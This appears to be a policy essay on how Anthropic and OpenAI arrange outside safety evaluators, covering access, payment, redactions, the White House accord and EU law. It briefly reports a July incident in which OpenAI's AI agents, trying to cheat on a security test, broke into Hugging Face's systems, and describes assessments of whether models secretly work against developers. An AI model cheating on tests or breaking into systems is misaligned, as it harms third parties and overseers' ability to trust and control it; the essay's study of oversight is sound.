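Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the second condition. The third condition rules out a bonus for a favorable report but would still allow the developer to pay a flat fee, even though the hope of another contract can also influence an evaluator.

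Anthropic argues that Accenture's experience with AI in ordinary businesses will help it evaluate models. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the agreement is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's evaluation fees, but not on its business selling Claude.

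### METR at Anthropic

METR has fewer financial ties to Anthropic and more access. Anthropic said on October 15 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

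Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly challenge those redactions without revealing the withheld information.

METR's *Featured Research* says that it takes no payment for risk assessments, though developers have let it use their models for free. METR also says that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. It announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Losing one developer's goodwill would therefore not bankrupt it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, nevertheless questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties affect METR's independence in appearance, whether or not they affect its judgment.

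METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also criticized the employee survey behind the report for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic still let METR test another model four months later and then gave it desks. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic admits only evaluators who please it, though one case can't show that evaluators can always criticize the company without losing access.

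Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
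- The third tier adds access close to an employee's. In October METR was the only evaluator in it.

Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the current review. Expanding rights in stages gives an evaluator time to earn trust, but it also discourages a first-tier evaluator from publishing, or even proposing, a harsh report that could hurt its chances of promotion. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by stating the criteria for promotion in advance and excluding the evaluator's findings from them.

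### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's largest published study of Anthropic shows how redactions can affect a report. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 and that AI caused most of the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

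The terms for this study allowed Anthropic broader redactions than the narrow ones it announced in October. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary, reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

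METR included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from speeding up further. Readers therefore cannot check METR's answer on that question.

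The study's conclusion was awkward for Anthropic. One METR employee, Ajeya Cotra, thought the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The study is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic does not suppress unwelcome conclusions. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic redacted only what it needed to protect trade secrets, because the people who could tell work for Anthropic or METR.

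### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four outside organizations, which it calls embedded assessors. Most of their work concerns alignment, or whether a model acts as its developers intend. The table draws on OpenAI's and Apollo Research's announcements, which Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length and limits |
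|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the employees they can speak to freely |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run in the first phase; the two sides have not agreed the scope of a second assessment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
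| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to verification in the strict sense, because it starts from four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. An auditor can check the claim about internal use against records of what the models did, but records cannot settle the claim about detection because it is partly a prediction.

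OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

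Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it will analyze models during training runs to help find faults and improve alignment. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An auditor that expects an acquisition offer from its client has reason to stay on good terms with it, but refusing such an offer is some evidence that a firm values its independence.

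### Is this employee-like access?

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

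Suppose five employees know about a problem and OpenAI has approved one employee in ten to speak to assessors. If it chose them at random, there would be a 59 percent chance that none of the five was approved. OpenAI can instead choose people who work on the subject, which would make the interviews more useful, or people who are unlikely to complain. An employee who has to go through her employer before speaking to an assessor may also decide to say nothing.

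Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves individual members of some assessment teams and can withhold information from Apollo for technical feasibility, security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the article takes these limits from the companies' own announcements. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

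OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can get a statement from OpenAI about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, says these assessors are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

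The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept its promise. Employees usually stay longer than six weeks and can talk to most of their colleagues without permission. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it could still keep the promise later. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, considers the projects a reasonable first step toward broader ones. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the current projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

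### Three dismissed employees

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety employees. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information in connection with an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organizations that investigated a serious incident in July. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access, though Altman had already promised them far more.

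All three say that OpenAI is backing away from Altman's promise. They may resent the company that fired them, but the published terms support much of what they say about access. Outsiders do not have enough evidence to judge whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, employees who saw colleagues fired over information shared outside the company may be more careful about what they tell the next assessor.

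A developer could limit this effect by telling employees in writing what they may share with an embedded evaluator. Private interviews would also help, if the evaluator did not have to tell the developer who said what. The open letter calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation, and the employees who talk to them need that protection at least as much.

### Who controls the report

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control in private negotiations. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed, and a week later it announced its agreement with METR.

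Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

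An approval right matters even if the developer never uses it. An evaluator who knows the developer will read the draft can leave out a doubtful criticism to avoid an argument, and no redaction mark will show the omission. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose time horizon METR could not reliably measure, and METR disclosed this requirement at the top of the post. METR was not paid for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

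The clearest evidence of indirect pressure comes from the July incident, in which AI agents at OpenAI, while trying to cheat on a security test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. The researchers planned a two-day visit to OpenAI but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit, after they had noticed gaps.

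OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their judgment in drafting and redacting the report.

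METR takes no payment for such work, so this is good evidence that the need for access alone can put pressure on an evaluator. It also suggests that an evaluator may hold back for a public-spirited reason, to avoid being shut out of the next investigation. A law requiring developers to admit investigators after a serious incident would remove that reason.

### What the evaluators asked for

On October 14 METR proposed its own terms for access. According to Reuters, it wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones reports that for experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

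Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced a day later, meets much of this. OpenAI's November agreement lets METR set priorities, but only within the selected training run and the access the two sides agreed on. METR had also wanted to analyze incidents inside developers, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluating organizations, has written a more general voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside tests. The open letter from September, which more than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October, also calls for broad access and independent control of findings. An evaluator can refuse work that doesn't meet these conditions. Because there are so few evaluators, a joint refusal would be a real threat to a developer, but the developer could then turn to a less scrupulous consulting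 firm.

| | Faculty at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | METR takes no pay; OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing |
| What they may see | Employee-like access promised, details unsettled in September | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, without customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Material chosen for each assignment, and approved employees |
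| What they may publish | Anthropic may approve reports by new evaluators | Findings without a veto, subject to narrow redactions | Findings after OpenAI removes confidential information |

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of the four measures in the one-page accord, which is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding". Under deadlines set on December 3, the companies have until December 31 to have an external auditor and until January 31, 2027 for a committee of their board to meet.

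The main objection is that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an external auditor or, as Reuters notes, how the reviews should work. A company could meet the deadline by naming a firm it already pays for other work, or by hiring a serious evaluator and giving it almost nothing to examine. Four weeks is also very little time to agree on access to a company's most valuable secrets, which favors evaluators who already have a relationship with the developer.

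OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, because the accord commits it to less than Altman promised. The board committee could help if it chose the auditor and received the report directly, since its members would be more independent of the managers whose work the auditor examines. But they would still represent the company's owners, and a rival or a regulator would have no say.

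### What the laws add

California legislators have considered two bills that would give the state a role in choosing auditors. OpenAI supports both, and says SB 813 would provide infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. Under a 2025 version of SB 813, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies that could certify developers who volunteered. Developers would choose from this restricted pool, as companies do with their financial auditors. Under a 2025 version of AB 1405, AI auditors would enroll with a state agency, and people could report auditors' misconduct to it.

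The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in 2025, goes further. It asks developers of the most capable models to have qualified independent evaluators test them, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer still appoints the evaluator. If it had to publish the list of applicants to a public call, outsiders could at least see whether it had turned away qualified candidates.

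In some cases, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission choose the auditor instead of the developer. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to settle whether it complies, or when the Commission is investigating systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. The developer can be fined for refusing. This comes closer to an auditor chosen independently of the developer than anything in the American agreements.

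### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit report can tell how thorough the audit was. The first level covers audits of particular systems over a limited time and is meant as a starting point for the industry. The second is meant as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The fourth involves continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

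Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to head policy research at OpenAI and now runs the auditing institute AVERI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) counts 47 co-authors on the paper. They have an interest in more audits, but the levels also make weak audits easier to recognize. Without the levels, OpenAI's six-week assignment for Transluce and METR's standing presence at Anthropic can both be called "embedded evaluation".

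A rival state would need close to the highest level, because it has to assume that the developer may cheat. No current agreement is designed to provide that. METR has much freer access to Anthropic than an evaluator who gets a login for a few days, but it works on hardware that Anthropic supplies and relies on records that Anthropic keeps.

Brundage and colleagues also want the auditors themselves to be audited. An oversight body for AI audits could register firms, inspect samples of their work and withdraw their accreditation, much as the PCAOB does in American accounting. But many of an embedded evaluator's files would be on the developer's systems, so the oversight body would need a right of access to the developer as well as the evaluator. Otherwise the developer could limit the inspection of the evaluator's work.

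The paper does not recommend a particular way of paying auditors. That is defensible because there is little evidence from AI itself, but the way auditors were paid did the most obvious damage in pollution audits and credit ratings. An oversight body would have to address payment in its first rules, since banning payment by developers would exclude Faculty and allowing it would require other safeguards.

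### Why developers want to choose

Few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and the developer knows better than a regulator who they are. A badly chosen evaluator could waste researchers' time and raise false alarms. These reasons would justify letting the developer object to an unqualified candidate, but not letting it make the final choice, because a panel of experts could judge competence too.

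Developers have good reason to fear leaks. An evaluator who spends months inside Anthropic will learn things that competitors would pay for, and might later work for one of them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a small nonprofit is still likely to be an easier target than the developer it evaluates.

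Reuters reports that the precautions under discussion include having developers' employees observe evaluators as they work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observation would make it difficult for evaluators to interview anyone in confidence. The restriction on working at two companies is reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organizations, each would depend on a single developer for all of its access, which would raise F.

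The best argument for letting developers choose their own evaluators is speed. METR had desks at Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's essay, whereas Gujarat's pollution board waited three years for a court to approve its reforms, and the SEC never set up an assignment system for credit ratings. Without a law, the alternative to an evaluator chosen by the developer may be no evaluator. That justifies letting developers choose for now, but it is a weaker reason to let them choose indefinitely. A regulator could take over the choice later without ending existing arrangements.

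Anthropic compared its agreement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank does not choose those inspectors or decide which documents they may see. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier lab.

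### Doubts about outside assessment

Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, leaving some problems unexamined. The Hugging Face investigation supports his view. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More staff would help, but if the number of records grows faster than the number of evaluators, the evaluators will keep relying on AI to read the records. The developer's opponents could then question whether the review was independent if the AI was the developer's own.

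Some sceptics think responsibility for safety should stay with the company. Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, argues that a company that isn't confident in a product's safety should not release it. An outside auditor can blur that responsibility if managers treat a clean report as permission to release. Anthropic has tried to address this concern in advance by saying that evaluators do not reduce its own accountability. But Huang's rule doesn't help a customer or government that doubts the company's confidence, and Nvidia sells chips to the developers that the rule would cover.

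Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organizations control oversight. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its blind spots could affect what the public learns about both companies. A second evaluator could catch some of what METR misses, but only if it examined the same developer.

Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the evaluation organization Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, is more worried about the leverage developers have over evaluators. She told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up in return for privileged access. Her concern is an argument against letting developers control access, not against outside assessment. For now, outside assessment is hard to separate from developer control, because American developers admit evaluators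 by choice.

### Compute use

None of the Anthropic or OpenAI agreements is meant to verify how much compute a training run used. METR's study of Anthropic came closest, because METR saw figures on the company's training compute in different areas of its work. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

This is useful evidence about a trend, from people who could ask questions about the figures. But Anthropic supplied the figures, and checking a declared total would require independent records, such as records of electricity use. METR's October access also excludes model architecture. If that exclusion covers the number of active parameters, METR could not use the token formula to calculate a run's compute.

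OpenAI has asked METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR will be able to sample checkpoints and the model's attempts at tasks, which are some of the records an auditor would need to re-run parts of the training. But its assignment is to look for misaligned behavior. To confirm that this was the largest run, METR would have to measure the others, which are outside the agreed scope.

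Embedded evaluators could still make an undeclared run harder to hide, because people who work in the building for months and talk to staff may hear about a large project that is missing from the documents. That depends on open conversations with staff, so METR's team at Anthropic is better placed to notice such a project than Apollo's team at OpenAI, though neither team has a mandate to look for one.

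### Can a rival or a foreign state choose?

The closest thing to an audit by a rival took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to OpenAI, each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published the results. Each had a commercial reason to look for faults in the other's work, but the exchange was voluntary and did not cover training records or compute.

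Foreign governments also test American models, usually with the developer's permission. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release in 2026 but could not verify that the final version of the model's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that in its own tests, the safeguards blocked all the serious attacks it had confirmed. The institute had the skill to check that claim and the backing of a government, but it had no right to delay the release until it had done so.

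The AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to appoint experts, so a foreign authority could choose who evaluates an American developer that sells in Europe. But the Commission is a regulator, and the EU is not the United States' main rival in AI. No agreement between the United States and China lets either country send inspectors to the other's developers.

An evaluator doesn't need permission to test a model whose weights are public. METR lists three assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, all done without company involvement. The developers could not choose METR, limit its time or edit its report. METR had only the finished models, however, so it could test their capabilities but not verify how much compute went into training them.
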